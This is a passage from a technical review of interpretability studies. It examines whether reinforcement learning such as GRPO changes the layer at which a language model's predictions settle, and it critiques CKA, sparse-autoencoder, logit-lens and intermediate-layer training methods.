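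Every version should then process the same stored text in the same prompt format. The text should include passages generated by the starting checkpoint and by each trained version, because Zhou's matched delay nearly vanished on text generated by the base models. At each token, the researchers would record the settling layer under the top-1 rule and the endpoint-matched convergence gap. They would measure the causal threshold layer on separate prompt pairs by swapping states at the last position.

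The main result would be

shift = average over tokens of ( settling layer after GRPO − settling layer after the control run )

Positions where the two versions end with different top tokens need a separate analysis, because their settling layers belong to different predictions. The researchers should also compare earlier checkpoints from each run at which the versions are equally confident, in case the settling layers differ only because one run made the model confident faster.

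If the unmatched convergence gap grows after GRPO but the settling layer and the causal threshold do not change, Pena's claim holds for that model, and training has mainly made the final prediction sharper. If the layer moves equally in the GRPO and supervised runs, the text is the likely cause. If it moves only in the GRPO run, that would be evidence that reinforcement learning itself moves the layer.

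A few training runs may not be enough to show that the layer stays put. If the average settling layer varies between seeds with a standard deviation of half a layer, three seeds per method give a 95% interval of about ±1.1 layers for the shift. That can't rule out a movement of one layer, even if the observed shift is zero. With five seeds per method, the interval narrows to about ±0.7. Measuring more tokens per run doesn't remove the variation between seeds, because all the tokens from one run share the same seed.

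The researchers would also need to show that their method can detect a shift when there is one. They could test it on Deng's training to reverse a model's preferred answers, which moved the last layer that disagreed with the output from 52% to 64% of depth in Qwen2.5 7B. If the method misses a shift of that size, finding no such shift after GRPO would be little evidence that none occurred.

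## Where in the network reinforcement learning changes representations

Several studies compare a model's internal states before and after reinforcement learning. None of them measures the settling layer, but their results are relevant because that layer can't move on a given text unless the states or the output step change. The results differ on where the states change: one study finds almost no change at any layer, while others find it mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Much of this difference seems to come from what each study measured.

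### What CKA compares

The most common measure is linear CKA, the similarity score introduced earlier for comparing layers. To compare two versions of a model, researchers run both on the same texts and record one state per text at a given layer. The states from the first version form the rows of a matrix X, and those from the second form the rows of Y. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

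where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from listing, for each version, how similar every pair of texts is, and then taking the cosine similarity between the two lists. A high score therefore means that texts with similar states before training still have similar states afterwards.

CKA ignores rotation, and it also stays at exactly 1 if training adds the same vector to every state, because the differences between the states don't change. But the added vector can change the output. If it points towards the token for a line break, a line break becomes more likely after every text.

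CKA can also stay close to 1 when the states change completely along a direction in which they vary little. Suppose they vary in only two directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Training leaves the first direction alone but scrambles the second, so that the new values are unrelated to the old ones. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

If the margin between "Rome" and "Paris" depends only on the second direction, every margin is now unrelated to what it was before training.

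### Almost no change after mid-training

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report scores of just this size in *PRISM*. They studied three models with 8 billion parameters each. Two are ordinary transformers, and the third, Nemotron-H, combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text differently from attention. The models had gone through mid-training, an extra stage of next-token training on about 27 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and science, and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 texts of each kind and averaged each text's states over all its positions.

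| Model | Lowest CKA at any layer, Wikipedia | Lowest CKA at any layer, arithmetic questions | MATH-500 pass rate before | MATH-500 pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Reinforcement learning raised Llama's pass rate by half but hardly changed the similarity score at any layer. Mid-training had a much larger effect on similarity. On arithmetic questions, the similarity between the base and mid-trained versions fell to 0.63 at Granite's last layer and to 0.41 at layer 48 of Nemotron-H, so the measure can detect large changes in these models. Runwal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works within the geometry that mid-training created.

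That seems right for the broad arrangement of texts, but the method would miss many changes in single predictions. It averages over positions, which dilutes a change at only a few tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, each position contributes 1% of the average. The texts were also articles and questions, not the long solutions that the models learned to write during reinforcement learning.

The printed formula also leaves out the subtraction of the averages. Without that step, the score is close to 1 whenever the states in each version share a large common component, however they otherwise differ. With a common component three times as long as the typical deviation from it, the score would be about 0.99 even if the deviations in the two versions were unrelated. The step was probably left out only in print, because it is part of the method's definition.

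The weights show a similar contrast. Mid-training changed more than 90% of them by over 1% of their starting value, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5% by that much. Runwal and colleagues call the reinforcement learning update sparse, but any sufficiently small update looks sparse with a fixed threshold. Rounding can also make small updates look sparse. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the unchanged weights in their own runs to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds very small updates away. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed just as well and the updates were no longer sparse.

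### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how much reinforcement learning with GRPO and supervised fine-tuning change a model's internal representations. They trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same prompts with each method. The supervised copies learned from prepared answers, which came from stronger models for the mathematics and science tasks. The researchers then chose copies with similar accuracy on the new task and ran them on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity of their representations to the original model's was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

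These scores aren't comparable with those in *PRISM* because they come from a variant called CKNNA. It counts only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both versions of the model, so it depends on the fine arrangement of the states. Shenfeld and colleagues don't give the layer either, so their result is evidence that GRPO changed the states less overall but doesn't show where it changed them.

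The difference may depend more on the source of the training answers than on the reward. In a science task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers. It changed the model's outputs about as little as GRPO did and caused similarly little forgetting of other skills. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers from other sources behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. They didn't report how similar the states remained to the original model's under these two methods. If that similarity follows the same pattern, the supervised control run proposed in the previous section, which uses answers sampled by the GRPO run, should leave the states much closer to the original than ordinary supervised fine-tuning does.

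Their theory helps explain how accuracy can rise so much with so little change. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. Among all the ways of always answering correctly, the one closest to the original model drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions:

new probability of a correct answer y = old probability of y / p

KL(new ‖ old) = −ln p

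Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct solution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. If the starting model answers correctly with probability 0.43, roughly the mid-trained Llama's pass rate, the divergence between the two is 0.84 nats for the whole answer. For a 1,000-token answer, that averages less than 0.001 nats per token.

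Real training will move the model further than this minimum. But the calculation shows that a large gain in accuracy doesn't require a noticeable change at most tokens. If the change is concentrated at a few tokens where the solution can go right or wrong, the settling layer could move at those tokens while its average over all tokens stays the same.

### Larger changes on requests for tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found larger changes in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. They were studying why reasoning training makes models more likely to invent tools, such as a nonexistent restaurant-address lookup. After GRPO on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, CKA similarity to the original model stayed above 0.9 at every layer on arithmetic questions, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests that needed an unavailable tool.

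Yin and colleagues interpret this as a disturbance of states outside the training domain. But Wikipedia articles are also unlike most reasoning problems, and the models in *PRISM* scored 0.9999 on them.

Another possible reason is that the tool requests are more alike. Many of them ask the model to "please use" a named tool, so their states may vary less to begin with. If the states vary along one direction only, CKA equals the squared correlation between the old and new values. When training adds an unrelated change with variance e to states with variance v,

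CKA = v / (v + e)

With e = 1, the score is 0.91 for v = 10 and 0.71 for v = 2.5. The same amount of change can therefore look much larger on a more uniform set of texts. Reporting the absolute size of the change along with CKA would help separate these explanations.

In another run, Yin and colleagues trained the model on tool use itself, with GRPO and a reasoning step before each call. They measured how similar the trained model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream each were to the original model's. All three scores fell smoothly with depth, and the MLP scores were slightly lower than the attention scores. But in *PRISM*, the attention weights changed more than the MLP weights. Both results can be true because an MLP's output depends on its input as well as its weights.

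How the change varies with depth is less certain. A second comparison of the tool-trained model with the original, also on the residual stream, found that similarity dropped sharply to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth fall. The drop was about as large for tool questions as for arithmetic, so in this comparison training on a domain didn't make the states in that domain change less.

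Each state includes the changes made by all the layers before it, so even a clear fall with depth wouldn't mean that reinforcement learning changed the later layers more. Finding which layers' weights are responsible would require an experiment like the one in which Zhou swapped MLPs between two versions.

### A change in the middle layers

The clearest claim about the middle of the network comes from Nagar and Tan's *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026). They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO to choose the best move on a given tic-tac-toe board, and its accuracy rose from 8% to 72%. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so they could run the model on all of them and label each one exactly.

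To see what organised the states, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then plotted the resulting states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours close together. They calculated an F-statistic for the map's main axis, which compares the variation between groups of boards with the variation within each group.

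At layer 12 of 28, the share of variation along the axis explained by whose turn it is fell from 49% to 5% during training (F-statistic 5285 to 316). The share explained by how far the game had progressed rose from 9% to 46% (F-statistic 274 to 2330). In later layers of the trained model, the turn again explained about half of the variation, as measured at layers 18 and 24.

Nagar and Tan conclude that GRPO reorganised the middle layers. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the axes of a t-SNE map have no fixed meaning. Rotating the map by 90 degrees could reduce the 49% almost to zero without moving any board relative to the others. The results for neighbouring layers suggest that the map's orientation did affect the figures. In the trained model, game progression explained 46% of the variation at layer 12, 13% at layer 13 and 32% at layer 14, although each layer only adds to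 the state before it.

They also ran a check without t-SNE, using the direction along which the original states vary most. In the middle layer, the share of variation that the turn explained fell from 0.15 to 0.06, while the share that game progression explained stayed near 0.20. This supports the claim that the turn became less prominent, but not the claim that game progression took over, because progression already explained more of the variation before training.

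Linear probes identified the turn and the stage of the game perfectly before and after training. Their scores for recognising strategic situations, such as having to block a win, only changed from 0.686 to 0.684, where 0.5 is chance. The model may have learned to use information that was already available, or to compute something these probes didn't test for.

### Where the trained model's move is determined

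Nagar and Tan also swapped states in the trained model, so their study comes closest to measuring the causal threshold layer. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in where one piece stood and had different best moves. They copied the state at the answer position from the run on one board, the donor, into the run on the other. After a swap at layer 25, the model played the donor board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a swap. Swaps at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

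The threshold in this model therefore lies between 75% and 89% of depth, later than the 62% to 71% that Pena reports for other models and prompts. It is also well after the layer where the representation of whose turn it is became less prominent. When Nagar and Tan pushed the states along the direction that separates the two players' turns, the model never switched to the other player's moves. So the change in the middle layers has not been shown to affect which move the model chooses.

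In one control, a state from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. Nagar and Tan take this as evidence that the swap depends on the content of the donor board. But if the state at layer 25 contained a finished move, a state from an unrelated board should transfer its move about as often as one from a similar board. Perhaps the last layers still use the board in the prompt to compute the output, and suppress many moves from unrelated boards because the square is occupied. In that case, the state at layer 25 doesn't fix the output by itself.

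The study gives no swap results for the model before GRPO, so it doesn't show whether GRPO moved the threshold. The same test would be hard to interpret on that earlier model because it rarely found the best move. A fairer comparison would count how often each version switches to the move it normally plays on the donor board.

### Sparse features in the late layers

A further study used the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct and also trained it with GRPO, but on mathematics, and found the largest changes near the output. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked individual SAE features over 13 checkpoints. If they had trained a separate SAE for each checkpoint, the features would have come out in a different order each time and there would have been no simple way to match them. They instead pooled the states from all checkpoints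 and trained one SAE per layer:

z = TopK( W_enc · x + b_enc )

x ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the state after standardisation, z holds the features' activations, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The dictionary stays fixed, so a feature means the same direction at every checkpoint, and its drift is

drift of feature f = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation at the start

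The largest drift at any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Part of this increase must come from accumulation in the residual stream. If every layer's contribution changed by the same amount, drift would roughly double between those layers when the changes were unrelated and roughly quadruple when they all pointed the same way. The measured drift grew 4.6-fold, so the late layers' contributions probably changed somewhat more than the early layers' did.

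Only about ten features changed substantially. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, the delimiters around formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps became stronger. Those that became weaker included features for the objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues conclude that a short run of reinforcement learning mainly changes how the model sets out its work.

If training gradually rotates a feature's direction, a sparse autoencoder with a fixed dictionary may show one feature weakening and another growing, as though the model had replaced one concept with another. Crosscoders learn a shared set of features for several models and can give the same feature a different direction in each, so they are better suited to distinguishing a rotated feature from a new one, including when comparing supervised and reinforcement-trained versions of a model.

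### Adding the features to the original model

Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened features matter by adding their directions to the original model's states at layer 27, with the same strength at every token. They measured both strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer inside the markers that the training rewarded, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the markers.

| | Original model | With added features | After reinforcement learning |
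|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Answers with the required markers | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, such steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain, but in this experiment the steered model's strict accuracy slightly exceeded the trained model's. Lenient accuracy changed only modestly, so most of the recovered gain came from formatting answers that the model could already find.

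This experiment also shows that two versions of a model can have a CKA score near 1 and still behave differently. Adding the same vector to every state at a layer leaves CKA at that layer at exactly 1 when both versions read the same text, yet this edit reproduced the main measured effect of the training. Layer 27 is at or next to the end of the network, so the edit acts almost directly on the token scores and requires no change in how the earlier layers compute an answer.

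When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training changed more than the format. They also found a small set of features whose removal sharply reduced mathematical accuracy. But adding those features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain, so the improvement in reasoning probably depends on a sequence of computations that a constant addition at one layer can't reproduce.

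### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Starting model | Reinforcement learning task | Measure | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runwal and colleagues | Three mid-trained 8B models | Reasoning problems | CKA, states averaged over positions | Almost none at any layer |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | A new task | CKNNA | Small, layer not given |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Arithmetic | CKA | Early and middle layers, on tool requests |
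| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Tool use | CKA | Growing with depth, or an early drop |
| Nagar and Tan | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Tic-tac-toe | Variation explained on a t-SNE axis | Middle layers |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Mathematics | Average feature activation | Late layers |

The two studies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model are the most useful to compare, because they share a starting model and an algorithm but locate the changes in different layers. Their tasks differ, and their measures detect different kinds of change. A shift that affects every text equally, such as a stronger tendency to start a new line, changes a feature's average activation but not the differences between boards. Training could also push the states for the two players closer together in the middle layers without changing the average over all boards. Both changes could occur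 in one model, but nobody has applied both measures to the same training run.

The starting checkpoint probably matters too. Mid-training had already lengthened Llama's typical answer to a competition problem from 158 to 1,052 tokens, so reinforcement learning didn't have to teach it to write out a solution. The Qwen model used the required answer markers only 9% of the time at first, so much of its early training could have gone into learning the format, which the mid-trained models may have needed less.

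Training length is harder to compare. In the feature study, about 86% of the strengthening happened within the first 50 steps, while the gains in reasoning came later. In *PRISM*, most of the change in the weights came in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps. Learning rates also differ. Shenfeld and colleagues used rates 10 to 50 times higher than Nagar and Tan did, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

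Other work on RLVR reports that the log-probabilities of tokens change almost linearly with the number of training steps. The weights or features could still change rapidly early on, because they are different quantities. But even a steady change in the output can make the settling layer jump. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 3 logits at the start of training, and the lead shrinks by 0.01 per step. Just after step 300, "Rome" moves ahead. If it takes the lead only in the last layer, the settling layer at that position becomes the last one, even though "Paris" may previously have settled at layer 18. With further training, "Rome" may take the lead at an earlier layer. The average settling layer could therefore depend on how many predictions had recently changed when training stopped.

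### From changed states to a settling layer

None of these measures can substitute for measuring the settling layer. Suppose token A trails token B by 0.4 logits at layer 20 and by 0.1 at layer 21, then leads from layer 22 to the end, so the prediction settles at layer 22. Now suppose training adds the same vector to every text's state from layer 10 onward, and this vector raises A's logit relative to B's by 0.5. A then leads at layer 20 already, so the prediction settles at least two layers earlier, but CKA remains 1 at every layer. CKA is also unaffected by the overall scale of the states, so it would not detect the kind of uniform compression that could explain Pena's report.

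CKA can also fall a long way without any settling layer moving, if training changes the states only in directions that don't affect which token ranks first. CKA scores are therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning moves the settling layer, whether they are near-perfect, as in *PRISM*, or lower, as in *The Reasoning Trap*. The missing step is to decode the states and find the settling layer of each prediction.

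## Training experiments that use the predictions of intermediate layers

Some recent training methods decode predictions from a model's intermediate layers during reinforcement learning. One rewards the prediction of a chosen layer, and another uses the layers' predictions to decide which part of an answer the model should rewrite. These methods are meant to improve reasoning scores rather than measure the settling layer, but the experiments show what happens when training acts directly on an intermediate prediction.

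### Each layer as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each possible action, which for a language model is each possible next token. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, extend the term to every layer:

p(l) = softmax( W · h(l) )

This is the logit lens without the final normalisation. They describe each layer's policy by its entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely:

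entropy(l) = − sum over tokens v of p(l)(v) · log p(l)(v)

Without normalisation, the entropy also depends on the length of the state. If only two tokens compete, with logits of 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.58 nats. If the state becomes five times as long without changing direction, the logits become 5 and 0 and the entropy falls to 0.04 nats. States usually grow longer with depth, so entropy would decline somewhat even if the layers only lengthened the state. Tan and colleagues left normalisation out because it made the entropy curves less stable and harder to interpret, but that is a weak reason to trust the curves without it.

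They measured entropy on the models' own answers to mathematics problems. It was high in the early layers and close to zero at the top in every model. In the Llama models, almost all of the fall came in the last three layers, while in the Qwen models it was spread over many layers.

They also decoded the output of each attention block and each MLP separately, and compared it with what went in:

entropy change(l) = entropy of the block's decoded output − entropy of its decoded input

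In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the MLPs raised entropy in layers 1 to 6, barely changed it in layers 7 to 26 and lowered it in layers 27 to 36. Tan and colleagues interpret these stages as exploring, retrieving stored knowledge and converging. In the Llama models, the MLPs raised entropy slightly in almost every layer and lowered it only in the last. The attention blocks raised entropy in Qwen3 but lowered it in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

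This interpretation is doubtful, because Tan and colleagues decode the input after the block's normalisation but decode the output without normalising it. A short output vector decodes to a nearly uniform distribution regardless of its direction, so a positive change may mean only that the MLP added little to the residual stream.

### Rewarding an intermediate layer

Bottom-up Policy Optimization, or BuPO, begins with a short phase in which the reward applies to one intermediate layer. The full model still writes the answers, and each answer gets its usual GRPO score A. For every token in an answer, the method computes how much the update has changed that token's probability at layer l, and maximises the average of a clipped product:

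ratio = p_new(l)(token) / p_old(l)(token)

objective = average over tokens of min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

Clipping limits the ratio to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 1% at layer l, the objective rewards raising it to 1.2% but no further in that update. Ordinary GRPO has the same form but uses the final distribution instead of p(l). BuPO switches to ordinary GRPO after the first phase.

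In the first phase, the gradient reaches only the unembedding and the layers up to l:

gradient for layer k = ∂objective/∂p(l) · ∂p(l)/∂h(l) · ∂h(l)/∂(weights of layer k), if k ≤ l

gradient for layer k = 0, if k > l

Tan and colleagues say that this avoids interfering with higher-level representations. The higher layers' weights stay the same, but their inputs change, so their states change too.

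The layer l is the last one at which the MLP's entropy change is positive, called the boundary layer. This is layer 6 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In two OctoThinker models, Llama models with extra mid-training, it is at or next to the second-to-last layer. (The setup gives layers 27 of 28 and 31 of 32, but the ablation gives 26 and 30.) In the Llama models, the first phase therefore rewards something close to the final prediction, so "bottom-up" is an odd description of the method there.

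The first phase lasted 30 steps for Qwen3-4B and 20 for the other models. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | BuPO | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.4% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5% | 64.2% | 66.4% | 2.1 |
| OctoThinker 3B | 1.7% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 1.0 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 3.8% | 24.1% | 27.8% | 3.7 |

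Repeating the runs with three random seeds gave similar gains of 2.0 to 3.8 points. The smallest gain, for OctoThinker 3B, depends on a score of 3.86% on the 2025 AIME competition, but the score in the main results is 0.42%. With the lower score, the gain would be 1.1 points.

With a longer first phase, Qwen3-4B ended up worse than before training. It scored 42.1% with 50 steps and 9.9% with 70, even though ordinary GRPO followed in both cases. A likely reason is that the later layers had learned to work with the old layer-6 states and couldn't adapt during the first phase, when their weights didn't change. In a separate run that rewarded only layer 6, the layer's predictions at first stayed close to those of later layers, then drifted away as the full model got worse at predicting text.

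In that run, the states at layer 6 also became more similar to those at the last layer. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers had acquired higher-level reasoning features. But the objective trains layer 6 to predict tokens through the unembedding, so its states have to move towards directions that the unembedding uses. The last layer's states already lie along such directions, so the two would become more similar even if reasoning did not improve.

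### How much the intermediate reward contributes

Most of the gain in Qwen3-4B can be reproduced without rewarding an intermediate prediction. As a control, Tan and colleagues ran GRPO with the learning rate of the layers above layer 6 cut to a tenth. The model scored 58.1%, so slowing the upper layers alone produced 3.0 of the 3.4 points. In OctoThinker 3B, the same kind of control did slightly worse than GRPO. This suggests that the intermediate reward matters in that model, though its gain was also the smallest.

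The choice of readout made a larger difference. Including the final normalisation, which turns p(l) into the ordinary logit lens, gave Qwen3-4B an average of 56.8%, halving the gain. Qwen3-8B scored 64.0%, slightly below GRPO. So the evidence that rewarding a logit-lens prediction helps is weak, at least for these two models.

The rule for choosing the layer also needs more testing. In Qwen3-4B, rewarding layer 26 or layer 35 first worked almost as well as rewarding layer 6, and all three averaged between 58.0% and 58.5%. The layer mattered much more in the other models. OctoThinker 8B, for example, scored 27.8% with its boundary layer but only about 4% with layer 6 or layer 16. Tan and colleagues tried only three widely spaced layers in each model, so a layer close to the boundary might work as well or better.

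Layer 6 of Qwen3-4B is 19 layers before the hard decision layer that Aravindan and Kejriwal report for that model. If 30 steps of training can make layer 6 better at predicting the model's tokens, some predictions might well become fixed earlier after training. Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether they do.

### Branching where the answer's profile changes

RLVR usually gives every token in an answer the same score, so a wrong step in a solution that happens to end correctly is rewarded too. One remedy is to go back to a point partway through the answer and have the model write several continuations from there. If they succeed at a different rate from the original, that helps show whether the next step was good. But if the outcome was already settled at that point, the continuations will all succeed or all fail, and the extra text is wasted.

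*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) introduces belief-shift branching, which places the branches where the model's expected answer changes most. Its white-box version works as follows:

1. Let the model write a complete solution and note its final answer.
2. Cut the solution at up to 16 line breaks. At each one, add a phrase such as "So the final answer is", followed by that answer.
3. Apply the logit lens at every layer and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
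4. Compare the results at consecutive line breaks, and branch just before the step that changed them most.

The third step gives a profile of the answer across depth:

b(l) = sum over answer tokens of log p(l)(token)

In the main experiments, the score for a step is the Euclidean distance between the profiles before and after it. The researchers call this the shape readout. An alternative readout uses what they call the lock-in depth, which is a kind of settling layer:

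lock-in depth = smallest l with | b(l) − b(L) | ≤ 0.1 · ( max b − min b )

score for a step = | lock-in depth after the step − lock-in depth before it |

Like the rule that Chen and colleagues use, this one picks the first layer that comes within the threshold, regardless of what happens in later layers. The threshold can also be loose. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −30 in the earliest layers and −0.1 (a probability of 90%) at the end. The range is 29.9, so a layer qualifies once the log-probability reaches −3.09, when the answer's probability is only 4.5%. Another token could easily be more probable at that layer.

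The researchers compared the readouts by training OLMo-3-7B on mathematics with each one. A baseline branched at the midpoint of every solution.

| Branching rule | OlympiadBench | AIME 2026 | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 28.2% | 11.2% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Shape | 30.0% | 14.4% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Lock-in depth | 27.9% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 22.8% |

Lock-in depth did slightly better than shape on average, but the safest conclusion is that the two readouts performed about equally well. The advantage comes entirely from the AIME, by far the smallest of the three tests, and shape is ahead by about a point on the other two together. Each row also reports the checkpoint that did best on these same tests, which makes small differences less reliable. If the advantage held up, it would suggest that a shift in the layer where an answer settles is a useful sign of an important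 step.

It isn't clear that reading intermediate layers is necessary. A black-box version of the method uses only the final output. It prompts the model for the answer at each line break and branches where the distribution over the answer's first token changes most (for code, it uses 16 tokens). The table gives average scores on mathematics and on programming.

| Branching rule | OLMo, maths | OLMo, code | Nemotron, maths | Nemotron, code | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, code |
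|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 19.5% | 31.0% | 40.9% | 64.5% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Next-token uncertainty | 20.7% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 62.9% | 28.7% | 31.7% |
| Change in final output | 23.3% | 34.9% | 45.1% | 64.0% | 28.7% | 32.2% |
| Change in layer profile | 22.2% | 31.5% | 45.1% | 62.8% | 29.6% | 31.4% |

Branching on the layer profile beat both baselines on mathematics in all three models, but on code only in OLMo. The version that uses only the final output did about as well on mathematics and better on code.

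Before any training, the researchers also tested how well each rule finds the steps where the chance of success changes. They estimated that chance by generating 16 continuations from each line break, then checked how well they could reconstruct the resulting curve from ten points chosen with each rule. On AIME problems, the shape readout closed only about 8% of the gap in error between random points and the best possible ones. The test did not include lock-in depth.

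This method uses the readout only to choose where to branch, and the rewards still come from checking finished answers. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* uses internal states in a similar supporting role. A small probe predicts the expected reward, partly from the model's hidden states. Training uses this prediction as the baseline for judging each answer, so it doesn't need a large group of answers to the same prompt. The probe doesn't decode a next-token prediction at each layer.

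### Training the output step first

Reinforcement learning can also change the weights of the unembedding. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) calls the unembedding the classifier and proposes training it first. GRPO updates only the unembedding in the first stage, with all other weights frozen, and then updates the whole model as usual in the second.

Part of the motivation comes from how an update to the unembedding spreads. Let f be the normalised final state in one context and f′ the one in another, where the model sampled token y and received reward r. To first order, the resulting update to the unembedding changes the logits in the first context by

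change in logits = η · r · ( f · f′ ) · ( e_y − p′ )

where η is the learning rate, e_y is 1 for token y and 0 for all others, and p′ is the model's prediction in the second context. If f and f′ point in similar directions and the reward is positive, the sampled token gains the most in the first context too, whatever that context is. Tomihari found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between the final states of different prompts in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. He uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident: it samples the tokens they already prefer and raises their scores widely.

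The training experiments used only Pythia-2.8B, with a reward model that scores general instruction following instead of an automatic check. During ordinary GRPO, the unembedding covered the distance to its final values faster than any other part of the network. Tomihari says it learns fastest, but the measure divides each part's change by its own total change, so it doesn't show that the unembedding changed most.

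Training only the unembedding barely improved the reward. Once training of the whole model began, the reward rose above that of ordinary GRPO after the same number of full-model epochs, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the two-stage run had also received an extra epoch of training. The two-stage run didn't reduce how far the final states moved from their starting point, and the average length of the unembedding's rows stayed the same to within 0.0001. Ordinary GRPO changed the rows for words such as "bringing" and "Several" the most, while the unembedding-only stage made its largest changes to the rows for tokens such as the line break and the end-of-text marker.

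### When the readout changes and the states don't

Tomihari's first stage has a consequence for every lens that reuses the unembedding, although he doesn't discuss it. On a fixed text, all the internal states are exactly the same before and after that stage, because none of the weights that produce them have changed. (This assumes that the model doesn't use the same matrix for its input vectors, as some models do.) CKA would be 1 at every layer. Yet the logit lens would give different predictions at every layer, because it decodes them all with the new matrix:

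change in logits at layer l = ( W_new − W_old ) · norm(h(l))

Training the unembedding can therefore move the settling layer. Suppose the prediction settles on "Rome" at layer 20, where "Rome" leads the line break by 0.3 logits. The lead is 0.6 at layer 21, 1.5 at layer 22 and 4 at layer 28, the last layer. If training the unembedding then raises the line break's logit by 1 at all of these layers, "Rome" trails by 0.7 at layer 20 and by 0.4 at layer 21, and leads only from layer 22 onward. Under the top-1 rule, the settling layer moves from 20 to 22, although the network processes the text exactly as it did before.

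Swapping internal states doesn't avoid the problem, because the swapped state still passes through the new unembedding. If a swap used to leave "Moscow" ahead of "Tokyo" by 1 logit, and the new unembedding raises "Tokyo" by 2 logits relative to "Moscow", the same swap now changes the answer to "Tokyo".

To separate the two effects, researchers could decode the states of both versions with the output steps of both versions:

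p(i, j, l) = softmax( W_j · norm_j( h_i(l) ) )

Here i is the version of the model that supplies the state, and j is the version that supplies the output step, meaning the final normalisation and the unembedding. If the shift appears when the new output step decodes the original states, the change in the output step is enough to explain it. If the shift appears when the original output step decodes the new states, the states must have changed. The mixed combinations don't correspond to any real model, and at some positions they will end with a different top token, so those positions need separate treatment. This problem doesn't arise if training leaves the output step frozen, as many LoRA runs do.

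Zhou's earlier results from exchanging MLPs between two versions of a model avoid this confound. The unembedding stayed the same, so it can't explain the resulting change in the convergence gap. In BuPO's first phase, however, training changes both the unembedding and the early layers, so either could cause a change in layer 6's entropy.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to the profile

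BuPO and belief-shift branching show that training can use intermediate predictions, but this doesn't mean GRPO moves the settling layer when it rewards only finished answers.

Tan and colleagues compared the entropy profiles of several models with those of the models they came from, such as Qwen3-4B with its base version, and found that further training hardly changed the profiles. They conclude that the profile depends mainly on architecture and pretraining. Pena makes a similar claim about the commitment layer.

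But none of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning. The post-training of Qwen3-4B also included supervised training, and the other models went through distillation or mid-training instead. An entropy profile also doesn't show which token is most likely. A layer that gives "Paris" 99% and a final layer that gives "Rome" 99% have the same entropy if the remaining 1% is spread in the same way. In the same Qwen3-4B pair, Zhou found that the post-trained version stays further from its final prediction in the late layers, so models with similar entropy profiles can still differ in this way.

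Tan and colleagues started their GRPO and BuPO runs from the same models, so the checkpoints would suit the before-and-after measurement proposed earlier. The BuPO run could also help check whether that measurement can detect a shift, since rewarding layer 6 should, if anything, make some predictions settle at an earlier layer.
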